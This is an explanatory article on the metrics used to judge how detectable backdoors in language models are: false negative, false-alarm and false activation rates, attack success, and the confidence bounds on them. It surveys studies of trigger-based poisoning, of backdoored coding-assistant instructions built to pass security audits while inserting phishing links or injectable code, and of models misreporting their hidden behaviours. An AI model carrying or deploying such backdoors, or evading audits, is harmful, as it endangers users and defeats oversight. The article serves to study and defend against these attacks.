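# False negative and false positive rates as measures of how detectable LLM backdoors are

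## Backdoors, auditors, users and the rates that describe them

A backdoor in a large language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output chosen by an attacker, called the target output, when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a pattern in code or some broader condition. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so everyday use and routine testing give little sign of the backdoor. Researchers usually measure this stealth by how often an inspection misses the backdoor and how often the target output appears without the trigger. Both measures are fractions, and papers differ in what they count in the numerator and denominator.

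*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example, in which a small model answers questions about capital cities. Users often add a guess, say Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model should ignore it and answer Lima. The backdoored version does this unless "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, in which case it agrees with whatever the user guessed. "Quartz ledger:" is the trigger, and agreement with the wrong guess is the target output. A user who does not know the phrase is very unlikely to type it.

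Khilar's backdoor sits in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Everyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor, and no readable text reveals it. Many products, however, are an unmodified model plus a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every user's message, and a backdoor can be a conditional rule hidden among those instructions. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, distinguish attackers by whether they can reach some of the training data, the model's parameters, or only the text that the model receives at run time. Tampering with data or parameters leaves the backdoor in the weights. A backdoor in the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can remove it by deleting the instruction. A reviewer can read an entire system prompt but needs some kind of instrument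 to inspect a file of weights.

### What an auditor counts

An auditor is a person, a program or another language model that inspects an item (a system prompt, a single input or a whole model) and decides whether it is backdoored. To measure how well an auditor works, a researcher needs items known to have a backdoor and a control set known to be clean. Each verdict falls into one of four cells. The figures below are invented.

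| | Auditor flags it | Auditor does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item has a backdoor | A = 10 | B = 30 | A + B = 40 |
| Item is clean | C = 5 | D = 95 | C + D = 100 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of backdoored items that the auditor did not flag, divided by the number of all backdoored items:

FNR = B / (A + B) = 30 / 40 = 75%

The false-alarm rate is the number of clean items that the auditor flagged, divided by the number of all clean items:

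False-alarm rate = C / (C + D) = 5 / 100 = 5%

The FNR uses only the upper row and the false-alarm rate only the lower one. An auditor that flags nothing at all has an FNR of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, and one that flags everything has the reverse, so neither figure means much alone. (Where the auditor returns a score, both also depend on the threshold at which the score becomes an alarm.)

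A false negative is a backdoor that the auditor missed, which the attacker counts as a success. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), which concerns backdoored instructions in coding assistants, therefore lists the FNR among its attack metrics and treats a higher value as better evasion. Papers on defence tend to report the complement, the true positive rate, which is A / (A + B), so an FNR of 75% is the same result as a true positive rate of 25%. Both rates apply only to one set of backdoors tested against one auditor, and a stronger auditor may catch backdoors that a weak one misses.

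Even the upper row depends on which samples count as backdoored, because some backdoors fire on only part of the inputs that carry the trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that measures how well a second model predicts the suspect model's text and raises an alarm when the two diverge. If a trigger is present but the backdoor doesn't fire, the text is ordinary, the prediction succeeds and there is no alarm. *SpecGuard* counts that as a false negative. *ConfGuard* (2025) treats a sample as backdoored only if the output contains the full target, whatever the input contained. If 90 of 100 inputs with the trigger activate the backdoor, and a detector flags exactly those 90, the FNR is 10 out of 100 by *SpecGuard*'s definition and 0 out of 90 by *ConfGuard*'s. *ConfGuard*'s definition seems more useful to a defender who wants to stop bad outputs, but for a defender trying to find out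 whether somebody is sending triggers, the ten inputs that didn't activate the backdoor are real misses.

### What a user meets

A user does not inspect the system and sees only its output, because the system prompt is usually hidden and the weights are on a server. The rates for users therefore describe how a backdoored system behaves on inputs with and without the trigger. To measure them, a researcher who knows which inputs contain the trigger runs the system on all the inputs and records whether the target output appears. The figures are again invented.

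| | Target output appears | Other output appears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the input | E = 190 | F = 10 | E + F = 200 |
| No trigger in the input | G = 2 | H = 498 | G + H = 500 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of triggered inputs that yield the target output, divided by the number of all triggered inputs:

ASR = E / (E + F) = 190 / 200 = 95%

The false activation rate is the number of trigger-free inputs that nevertheless yield the target output, divided by the number of all trigger-free inputs:

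False activation rate = G / (G + H) = 2 / 500 = 0.4%

Clean accuracy needs one more count from the lower row. If K is the number of trigger-free inputs that the system answers correctly, and K is 440 here, then:

Clean accuracy = K / (G + H) = 440 / 500 = 88%

An attacker wants a high ASR, a low false activation rate and clean accuracy no worse than without the backdoor. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, its level before the backdoor.

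The remaining 12% of answers are not necessarily false activations, because a wrong answer may not be the target output. If the user guesses that Quito is the capital of Peru and the model says Bogotá, the model has made an error but has not given the target output. The target output can also be correct. One task in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* is to judge whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and the target output is the label "safe". When the code really is safe, an assistant with no backdoor would give that label too. For such tasks, the false activation rate needs to be compared with a baseline rate, which is how often a system with no backdoor gives the target output on the same inputs. Only the excess over the baseline can be attributed to the backdoor. The capital-city example also needs a baseline, because models sometimes go along with a user's wrong guess even without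 a backdoor.

The lower row also depends on which inputs the researcher tests. General questions about cooking or history are unlikely to come close to meeting an attacker's condition. Near-trigger inputs, which resemble the trigger or contain part of it without meeting the condition, are a harder test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) includes a backdoor that produces a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but should stay off when the books are merely the topic. A calm question about Hogwarts is a near-trigger input for this backdoor. A false activation rate measured only on cooking questions would not show how the system responds to the Hogwarts question.

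A low false activation rate also does not guarantee that users rarely see the target output. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests three everyday words as triggers. In its training set, "please" appears in 0.1% of the clean coding instructions, "function" in 15% and "given" in 23%. If real requests resemble those instructions, nearly a quarter of them would contain the trigger "given" by accident. These requests count as triggered inputs, in the upper row of the table, so programmers could see the target output every day even if the false activation rate were zero.

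### Two quantities called "false positive rate"

Papers use the name "false positive rate", often abbreviated FPR, for both C / (C + D) and G / (G + H). In *ConfGuard*, the FPR is a false-alarm rate, the proportion of clean inputs that the detector wrongly identifies as triggered. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), on auditing text classifiers, uses the term in the same way and sets its detector so that false alarms on clean data should stay within a chosen limit. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, the FPR is instead a false activation rate, the proportion of clean inputs on which the backdoored model still produces the backdoor output. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), on agents that call external tools, also uses FPR for a false activation rate, which it measures on 5,000 general-purpose queries.

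The two FPRs are easy to confuse because both may be measured on "clean inputs", and in principle on the same prompts. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 trigger-free prompts through a backdoored model with a detector attached. The detector raises an alarm on 50 of them, and the model gives the target output on 2. The detector's FPR is then 5%, and the backdoor's FPR, which counts target outputs produced without the trigger, is 0.2%. A low detector FPR helps defenders by making the detector more practical to use, but a low backdoor FPR helps attackers because users are less likely to notice the backdoor.

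The FNR and FPR in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* describe different systems. The FNR counts instructions that a security auditor failed to flag, and the FPR counts inputs on which the assistant misfired. In most of statistics, an FNR and an FPR reported together describe the same test. A reader who takes both as the auditor's error rates would conclude that it seldom flags clean instructions, which neither rate measures.

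Some papers use other, clearer names. *MEGen* (2024) calls the false activation rate the "false triggered rate" and reports a maximum of 1.4% across five datasets, with most values below 0.5%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses "false-positive rate" only for false alarms and lists the backdoor's behaviour with and without the trigger in separate columns, which avoids the ambiguity. *DyePack* (2025) uses backdoors for a benign purpose, to show whether a model has trained on a benchmark's test questions. It gives "false positive rate" a third meaning: the probability that an uncontaminated model would show at least as many activated backdoors as the model under test. With one backdoor planted and none activated, that probability is 100%, because every model shows at least zero. The 100% means that there is no evidence of contamination, though it would look very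 bad if misread as a false-alarm rate.

From here on, "false-alarm rate" means the share of clean items that an auditor wrongly flags, and "false activation rate" means the share of trigger-free inputs that produce the target output, even where a paper uses other names.

### How much a small count can support

All of these rates are proportions from a limited number of trials, and the most attractive results are at the extremes, 0% or 100%: no false alarms, no false activations, or every backdoored item missed. The textbook error bar, which is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails at these extremes. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of trials, so it is zero when p is 0 or 1, and the interval shrinks to a point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe this collapse as one sign of a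 wider problem. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, does not rely on that approximation. Let X be the number of events in n trials. The upper limit is the rate at which a result of X or fewer events would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which X or more events would have a probability of 2.5%. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets out, the two limits are quantiles of beta distributions, which most statistical software can compute:

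Lower limit = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(X, n − X + 1)

Upper limit = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(X + 1, n − X)

For zero events no software is necessary. If the true rate is p, the probability of no event in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.025 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The lower limit is zero. For n events in n trials the interval is the mirror image, from 0.025^(1/n) up to 1.

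If an auditor reviews 100 clean items and flags none, the observed false-alarm rate is 0%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 3.6%. An auditor with a true rate of 2% would still get this result about 13% of the time. If an auditor misses all 100 of 100 backdoored items, the 95% interval for its FNR runs from 96.4% to 100%.

The upper limit is much higher for smaller control sets. One version of Khilar's detector flagged 0 of 6 clean models, which gives an upper limit of 46%. Getting the limit below 0.1% takes 3,688 clean items with no false alarms. Some authors use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side and replaces 0.025 with 0.05. This bound is 3.0% for 0 of 100, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detectors of machine-written text, calculates that 2,995 error-free documents bring it below 0.1%. Readers comparing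 two papers should check which bound each one used.

Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval is the best default. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time over repeated experiments, whatever that rate is, but it is wider than the common alternatives. Thulin puts the average difference at about 1/n for n trials, or one percentage point for 100 trials. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too conservative and recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian one. The choice hardly matters when the observed rate is zero. With 0 of 100, the Wilson upper limit is 3.7%, and the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is 3.6%.

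Independence matters much more. The formula treats the trials as separate draws from one population, with n fixed in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that documents with a common author or prompts with a common origin can break the independence assumption, and that a researcher who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different procedure. Backdoor test sets can have the same problem, because a researcher can easily produce 100 prompts by rewording ten questions ten times each. If every version of a question gives the same result, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the upper limit for zero events is 31% instead of 3.6%. The interval also applies only to the population the trials came from, so 100 cooking questions with no false activations put no limit on the false activation rate for near-trigger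 inputs.

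## The 2021 measures for text classifiers

Near-trigger inputs were already a problem for backdoors in text classifiers, which assign each text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Around 2020, papers on these backdoors mainly reported the ASR and clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) objected that a backdoor can do well on both and still be easy to notice. They proposed separate measures for two groups who might notice it. The Detection Success Rate (DSR) measures how often system deployers, who run the classifier, find a trigger when they screen incoming text. The False Triggered Rate (FTR) measures accidental triggering by system users, who write ordinary text.

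### Detection Success Rate

Attackers often chose a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger, because ordinary users hardly ever type it. A string like that looks out of place in a sentence, and a language model can put a number on this. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of m words it is:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to word i given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. An unexpected word has a very low probability and raises the perplexity, so deleting it should lower the perplexity.

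To compute the DSR, Yang and colleagues take each text that contains the trigger and, for every word in it, compute the perplexity of the text without that word. They then mark the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. The DSR is the share of triggered texts in which the trigger is among the marked words.

They also derive a bound that explains why the procedure finds rare words. It applies to a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it:

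PPL without word j ≤ C × [f(j) / p(j−1, j+1)]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL^(m/(m−1))

In this formula, f(j) is the frequency of word j in the model's training text, p(j−1, j+1) is the probability of finding its two neighbours side by side, and C is a constant close to 1. If the trigger is very rare and interrupts a common phrase, the term in square brackets is tiny and the perplexity must fall. For common words, the bound is too loose to show whether the perplexity falls, and the evidence for the procedure comes from experiments.

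The quantity 1 − DSR is the share of triggered texts in which the check misses the trigger, so it resembles an FNR. The check has no matching false positive rate, because it marks 10% of the words in every text, clean or not, and never decides whether a text contains a trigger. A deployer is meant to delete the marked words before classification, and the effect on clean texts would then appear as lost accuracy, which the DSR doesn't measure. Marking 10% of the words at random would find a one-word trigger about 10% of the time, so a DSR of 10% would be no evidence that the check works.

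The paper's criterion for finding the trigger also depends on the type of trigger. A one-word trigger must be marked. For a trigger sentence, more than half of its words must be marked, because Yang and colleagues say the backdoor stops working once that many words are removed. For a trigger made of several separate words, one marked word is enough. The rule for sentences is almost impossible to satisfy on short texts. The trigger sentence for tweets has ten words ("Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing"), and the tweets average 17. A tweet of that length with the trigger added has 27 words, of which the check marks two or three, but a success requires six. The reported DSR of 0.00% for this trigger is therefore largely a result of the check marking too few words, and is weak evidence that the sentence looks natural.

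### False Triggered Rate

The deletion check mostly misses a trigger that is a whole sentence, but people may write parts of such a trigger by accident. The paper's main example is a film-review classifier with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Many reviewers might write that they watched the movie last weekend, though few would write the exact sentence.

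To measure the risk for one fragment S, Yang and colleagues take all clean test texts whose true label is not the target label, insert S into each and run the backdoored classifier:

FTR(S) = texts classified as the target label / all texts with S inserted

They leave out texts that truly belong to the target class, because a correct classifier would give those the target label anyway. The FTR of a complete trigger T is the average over k fragments:

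FTR(T) = [FTR(S₁) + FTR(S₂) + … + FTR(Sₖ)] / k

This is a false activation rate measured entirely on near-trigger inputs.

Yang and colleagues insert each fragment into the same test texts, rather than finding texts that already contain it and counting how many get the target label, for two reasons. First, a phrase that is common in daily life may still appear in only a handful of test texts, which makes the rate inaccurate. Second, the texts that happen to contain one fragment differ from those that contain another, so comparing two fragments would partly mean comparing two sets of texts. When the texts are the same, any difference between two fragments' rates comes from the fragments.

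The drawback is that the FTR measures how often a fragment triggers the backdoor when users write it, but not how often they write it. If a fragment has an FTR of 90% and appears in one in 100 negative reviews, the backdoor misfires on about nine in every 1,000 negative reviews, compared with nine in every million if the fragment appears in one in 100,000. A deployer would need usage data to tell these cases apart.

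The film-review experiment used BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and the IMDB collection of reviews. The table gives the share of non-target reviews that each model assigned to the target class after the insertion.

| Inserted text | Backdoored model | Clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full trigger sentence | 95.97% | 6.21% | 89.76 points |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% | 6.90% | 87.51 points |
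| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% | 6.70% | 85.95 points |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% | 5.77% | 33.82 points |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the full trigger. The clean model's 6 to 7% is roughly its ordinary error rate, since it classifies 93.46% of unaltered reviews correctly.

Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem. The backdoored model scored 93.41%, a difference of 0.05 points, or about a dozen of the 25,000 test reviews. Presumably very few of the test reviews contained anything close to the trigger sentence, which is why Yang and colleagues inserted the fragments themselves.

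They looked for an explanation in the model's attention scores, the weights that control how much each word contributes to the representation of the text. In the backdoored model, the last layer's scores were concentrated on the trigger sentence, with almost no weight on the rest of the review. A fragment of the trigger still received a large total score. They suggest, only as a possible mechanism, that the backdoor activates when enough of the trigger's words are present. The number of words can't be the only factor, because the fragment about the nearby cinema is longer than the one about last weekend but activated the backdoor less than half as often.

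The published FTR for this trigger is 63.85%, the average of five fragments whose individual rates range from 12.31% to 94.41%, so it depends on which fragments the researchers thought of. The average was 75.55% with three fragments, 66.01% with seven and 64.43% with nine, and Yang and colleagues conclude that five are enough. These figures show that the average stabilizes for their own list, but not that the list resembles what reviewers write. The average also weights likely and unlikely phrases equally. Some entries are not strictly fragments. For example, "My friends have watched this movie last weekend" changes the order of the words, and it activated the backdoor in 80.31% of reviews.

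### Results for three kinds of trigger

Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger on five datasets: a single rare word, a full sentence, and their own proposal, a combination of three ordinary words meant to work only when all three are present. The new measures showed clear differences between the triggers, while the older ones showed little. The ASR was above 95% in all fifteen tests, and performance on clean texts was never more than 0.7 points below that of the clean model.

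| Dataset | Rare word, DSR | Sentence, DSR | Sentence, FTR | Three words, DSR | Three words, FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.85% | 1.00% | 8.35% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 99.48% | 0.02% | 55.23% | 0.16% | 4.11% |
| Yelp (restaurant and other reviews) | 98.28% | 0.01% | 72.02% | 6.68% | 5.50% |
| Twitter (toxic posts) | 69.60% | 0.00% | 88.00% | 0.09% | 8.89% |
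| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 70.36% | 1.16% | 99.23% | 1.92% | 10.27% |

Deployers could find the rare words easily, and users would often set off the sentence triggers. The rare words have no FTR, because a single word has no fragments. The DSR for rare words is lower on the two toxicity datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unusual swear words already in those texts, which can take the trigger's place among the marked words.

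The low FTRs in the last column are even lower after subtracting the rate at which a clean model gives the target label. For the three IMDB fragments with published clean-model rates, the three-word backdoor has an average FTR of 8.12%, and the clean model's rate is 6.46%. The backdoor therefore accounts for only about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 69 for the sentence trigger.

The detailed FTRs also contradict the rule for detecting sentences. "Here are my thoughts" contains only four of the ten words in the Twitter trigger, but it activated the sentence backdoor in 99.42% of cases. A deployer could therefore delete more than half of the sentence, record a successful detection and leave a working trigger in the text.

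Both measures should be read alongside the ASR. The DSR depends only on the text and the language model that computes perplexity, so it is the same whether or not the backdoor works. In one test, further training on clean tweets left a rare-word backdoor with an ASR of 34.39%, but the DSR was still 69.60%. A backdoor that hardly works can also have a low FTR, which looks good for the attacker if the ASR is not reported. After further training on clean film reviews, one three-word backdoor had an FTR of 9.16% and an ASR of only 40.21%.

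### Criticism and the clean-model baseline

Both measures assume that the trigger consists of words that one can delete or insert separately. Some other triggers of the period were a grammatical structure or a literary style, which an attacker applies by rewriting the whole text. No single word carries such a trigger, so the deletion check cannot detect it, and it is unclear what fragment of a style one could insert.

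*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a toolkit called OpenBackdoor and used it to test a range of attacks and defences, including ONION, the filter from which the DSR derives. On a set of short film reviews, ONION cut the ASR of a rare-word backdoor from 100% to 20.50%. The ASR remained at 95.50% when the trigger was an inserted sentence, 92.65% when it was a grammatical structure and 82.55% when it was a style. ONION also reduced the accuracy of a model with no backdoor from 91.10% to 86.77%, an effect on clean text that the DSR leaves out.

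In place of the DSR, Cui and colleagues recommend reporting how much the trigger changes a text's perplexity and its number of grammar errors, both of which can be computed for any trigger. On the same reviews, rare words raised the average perplexity by 413 and an inserted sentence lowered it by 142. Cui and colleagues also add a score for how well the altered text keeps its original meaning, since a change of meaning could change the label without any backdoor. None of these measures replaces the FTR, because all three describe only the triggered text. A sentence trigger that half the users set off by accident could still do well on all of them.

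The concern about meaning leads to the baseline rate. Cui and colleagues found that models trained without any poisoned data still gave the target label to around 20% of the triggered texts. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed subtracting this part. Their attack success rate difference (ASRD) compares two models on the same triggered texts:

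ASRD = | ASR of the backdoored model − ASR of a clean model |

Subtracting the clean model's rate changes the ASR little for some triggers. A rare-word backdoor in BERT had an ASR of 100% on short film reviews, and the clean model's rate was 8.92%, which leaves an ASRD of about 91 points. For style triggers, the subtraction removes nearly all of the ASR. When Shen and colleagues rewrote hate-speech test texts in the style of song lyrics, the backdoored model gave the target label 90.93% of the time and the clean model 90.75%, so almost none of that ASR came from the backdoor. They attribute the high baselines to some rewritten texts being so unlike the training data that any model may misclassify them (21.1% of the test texts in one experiment), and to others changing meaning in the rewriting, which made the target label correct.

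A low ASRD doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor is weak, because the clean model's own rate limits how much a backdoor can add. When short film reviews were rewritten as poetry, the clean model already gave the target label 79.45% of the time, so a backdoor could add at most 20.55 points. The measured ASRD was 13.90 points, which is a small part of the total but about two thirds of the possible increase. The ASRD is also an absolute value, so a backdoored model that gave the target label less often than the clean one would still get a positive score.

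A baseline also applies only to the set of texts it was measured on. For style triggers on the same film-review dataset, Shen and colleagues report clean-model rates of 79 to 85%, while Cui and colleagues report 29.02% for a model trained after all poisoned samples were removed. The cause of this gap is unclear. Subtracting the higher baselines leaves the style backdoors in BERT with 6 to 15 points, and subtracting the lower one leaves 48. A baseline borrowed from another paper could therefore be badly wrong, even for the same kind of trigger on the same dataset.

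### Fragments and near-triggers in later language models

Later papers kept the name "False Triggered Rate" (FTR) but did not always test on fragments of the trigger. *MEGen* computes it on clean inputs, a method by which the sentence trigger in the film-review classifier would probably have looked harmless. The baselines also differ. A film-review classifier gives the target label by mistake in 6 or 7% of cases, whereas *MEGen* looks for specific harmful content in generated text, which a clean model would rarely produce in a news summary. *MEGen*'s maximum FTR of 1.4% and the 8.35% in the 2021 paper therefore don't show which backdoor is better hidden. The backdoor in *MEGen* is meant to respond to the trigger word together with the word before it, so testing the trigger word in a different context would have been closer to the 2021 test.

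Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, did test partial triggers. They had FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model trained to follow instructions, classify reviews as positive or negative. The ASR was 99.23% with the trigger "tell me seriously" at the end of short reviews of films, and 20.94% with "seriously" alone. A model trained without the backdoor gave the target label to 9.87% of the reviews with the full phrase, so perhaps 11 points of the 20.94% came from the backdoor.

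Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that newer models had learned to respond only to the complete trigger. For the trigger "Give your honest opinion", the fragment "Give your honest" still had a success rate of 90.68% on short film reviews. On full-length film reviews the rate was 46.52%, possibly because three words matter less in a long text. Synonyms could also activate a backdoor, which an FTR averaged over fragments would not measure. "Tell me earnestly" activated the first backdoor in 97.48% of the short reviews and "tell me sincerely" in 90.68%, but "tell me solemnly" did so in only 16.34%.

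Raghuram and colleagues present these figures as tests of robustness, since an attacker may want the backdoor to survive small changes to the trigger. Yang and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a weakness that exposes the backdoor to users. The right reading depends on who is likely to type the altered phrase.

All of these experiments used models that are small by present standards. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. Its main finding is that the ASR depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned training examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The paper also measures accuracy on near-trigger inputs, called near-trigger accuracy, and describes both this and clean accuracy as remaining high. If the target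 output always counts as an error, the false activation rate on near-trigger inputs can't exceed 100% minus the near-trigger accuracy.

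## Backdoored instructions in customized coding assistants

The natural place for a backdoor in a customized assistant is the system prompt, rather than the weights, where all the classifier backdoors were. The person who builds the assistant writes the system prompt but cannot change the model. OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gems let anyone write instructions for an existing model and publish the result. The platform can read those instructions, but users normally cannot.

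In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues measured how often audits on each side miss a backdoor and how often backdoored coding assistants misfire. They selected the backdoored instructions to pass a security audit, so their results apply to instructions that are unusually hard to catch.

### Tasks and target outputs

The assistants ran on Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the test inputs came from SALLM, a collection of 100 coding prompts built around known security weaknesses. There were three tasks, one with two versions.

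| Test | Ordinary task | Target output | How the researchers recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Name the security weakness in a piece of code, or answer "safe" | "safe", although the code has a weakness | The label |
| Comment generation | Describe what the code does | A comment with a link to a look-alike of an official download page | The link |
| Code generation, web pages | Write code that displays a page | Code that lets an outsider run scripts in a visitor's browser | A text pattern |
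| Code generation, databases | Write code that queries a database | Code that lets a user's input alter the query | A text pattern |

A text pattern can miss insecure code written in another way, and it can match code that is harmless in its context. The ASR and the false activation rate are therefore approximations for code generation.

### Results of the two audits

In the platform-side audit, a language model reads the whole instruction and labels it BACKDOOR or NO-BACKDOOR. In the user-side audit, the researchers load the instruction into a working assistant and ask it whether its externally observable behaviour gives credible evidence of a backdoor. The assistant answers with one of the same two labels.

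Chen and colleagues first ran both audits on instructions from five earlier attacks, which concerned sentiment classification and arithmetic. GPT-5.4 was the platform-side auditor.

| Earlier attack | FNR, platform-side | FNR, user-side |
|---|---|---|
| InstructionAttack, three variants | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| BadChain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| DarkMind | 0.2 | 0.4 |

InstructionAttack states its trigger rule explicitly, and both audits detected it every time. BadChain and DarkMind, which act on the model's step-by-step reasoning, sometimes went undetected. Neither audit flagged any of the clean counterparts.

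On the coding tasks, the selected instructions had a false negative rate between 0.6 and 1.0 in every combination of model, test and audit. Their false activation rate was zero in most settings and never above 0.259. The researchers also adapted the earlier attacks to code for comparison. The auditors almost always flagged InstructionAttack, and some of the adapted attacks gave the target output on more than half of the trigger-free inputs in some settings.

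The size of the selected instructions' lead on the FNR is less clear. The introduction says the strongest comparison attack reached at most 0.4, while the results section says the selected instructions had the best FNR "in the majority of cases". If their lowest value was 0.6 and no comparison attack exceeded 0.4, they would have been best in every case, not just most. The 0.4 may come from the first experiment, in which case some comparison attack probably exceeded it on the coding tasks.

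### Whether self-judgement measures what a user notices

The user-side audit is a doubtful stand-in for a user who probes an assistant from outside, because the assistant can see the system prompt when it answers and a user cannot. The assistant is told to judge only from observable behaviour and not to reveal hidden instructions, but nobody can check whether it follows the first part. If the audit question opens the conversation, there is no behaviour to observe yet.

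In the first experiment, the assistants flagged all three variants of InstructionAttack in every run, which suggests that they used the text of their own instructions and recognized the rule there. A user who never typed the trigger would have seen only normal answers and had no grounds for calling the assistants backdoored.

When a backdoor is in the weights, there is no text to read, and a model's judgement of itself may have little to do with its visible behaviour. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked models with seven or eight billion parameters to name their own triggers. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 to 1. Across five backdoors, no model scored above 0.008 until the researchers trained it to find its trigger, after which the scores were between 0.54 and 1.00. One of the backdoors made the model write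 gibberish on every triggered request, which any user who saw it would have noticed at once, but the model could not name the trigger before the extra training.

This evidence only partly applies here. Naming a trigger is harder than answering yes or no, and a model that cannot reconstruct a rule from its weights might still recognize one in its system prompt. The task also requires the model to propose exactly one trigger, so even a clean model would have to name one, and the scores therefore do not measure false positives.

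In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested eight versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. Seven each had a different hidden behaviour, and the eighth, a control, had none. They asked each version 100 general questions about unusual behaviour. By default, the models mostly did not report their hidden behaviour. An add-on from earlier research, which trains models to describe themselves, worked almost perfectly on some versions and not at all on others. Across all eight versions, 59% of its answers confidently described the wrong behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own add-on reduced this to 29%. On the control, most of the earlier add-on's wrong answers were invented quirks, which an investigator without a control could have mistaken for real hidden behaviours.

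A model can describe itself accurately without observing itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that described their own trained preferences fairly well, and notes that they may have retrieved a stored fact about themselves without monitoring how they make decisions. A customized assistant has such a fact in its instructions. The user-side audit is probably best understood as the assistant rereading the instruction while also following it. The audit's FNR should not be read as the share of backdoors that users would fail to notice.

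Chen and colleagues suggest a future defence that would come closer to observing behaviour. An auditor would identify the conditional rules in an instruction, run pairs of inputs with and without each condition, and flag the instruction if the condition consistently made the output less safe. To measure the audit's false-alarm rate, a researcher would need clean instructions with legitimate conditions, because clean instructions without conditions would be too easy a test. One such condition might be a rule to give extra security advice when the code handles passwords.

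### One paper with two false positive rates

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* uses "FPR" for two quantities. In the first experiment, on the earlier attacks, it is the rate at which the auditor flags clean instructions. In the main experiment, it is the rate at which the backdoored assistant activates its backdoor on ordinary inputs. The maximum of 0.259 comes from the main experiment, so it means that one assistant's backdoor activated on about a quarter of the ordinary inputs, not that auditors rejected a quarter of all clean instructions.

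FPR may not mean the false activation rate throughout the paper. The main results list an FPR for each of the two audits, but a false activation rate should be the same under both because the auditor plays no part in it. For InstructionAttack on comment generation, one model has an FPR of 0.333 under the platform-side audit, while all four models have an FPR of zero under the user-side audit. The user-side figures may use the first meaning of FPR, or the researchers may have run the assistants differently for that audit. The platform-side figures therefore seem safer to read as false activation rates.

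The same results include an "FNR" of 1.000 for benign instructions. A false negative is a missed backdoor, so a benign instruction cannot produce one. The figure presumably means that the auditors never flagged a benign instruction, which would be a false positive rate of zero.

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025), a study of smaller code models, uses a separate term, False Trigger Rate, for how often a model produces the target output on clean samples.

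### The missing trigger-free inputs

In the comment-generation test, the trigger was a line that imports Flask, a Python framework for building websites. The researchers chose all 72 test samples because they contained that line, so there were no trigger-free inputs on which to count false activations. Even an assistant that added the look-alike link to every comment would have had a perfect ASR on this set.

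Chen and colleagues solved this with a separate control set of 28 SALLM samples that do not import Flask. SALLM has 100 prompts, so these appear to be all the samples left after the 72 that do. The control set makes it possible to measure a false activation rate, but the two groups differ in more than the trigger, since the 72 samples are all web code and the 28 can be anything else in the collection. Near-trigger inputs would be a stricter test, for example a website built with a different framework, or a file that mentions Flask in a comment but does not import it. The paper gives one rate for the whole control set, so it is unclear how the assistants behaved on any such samples.

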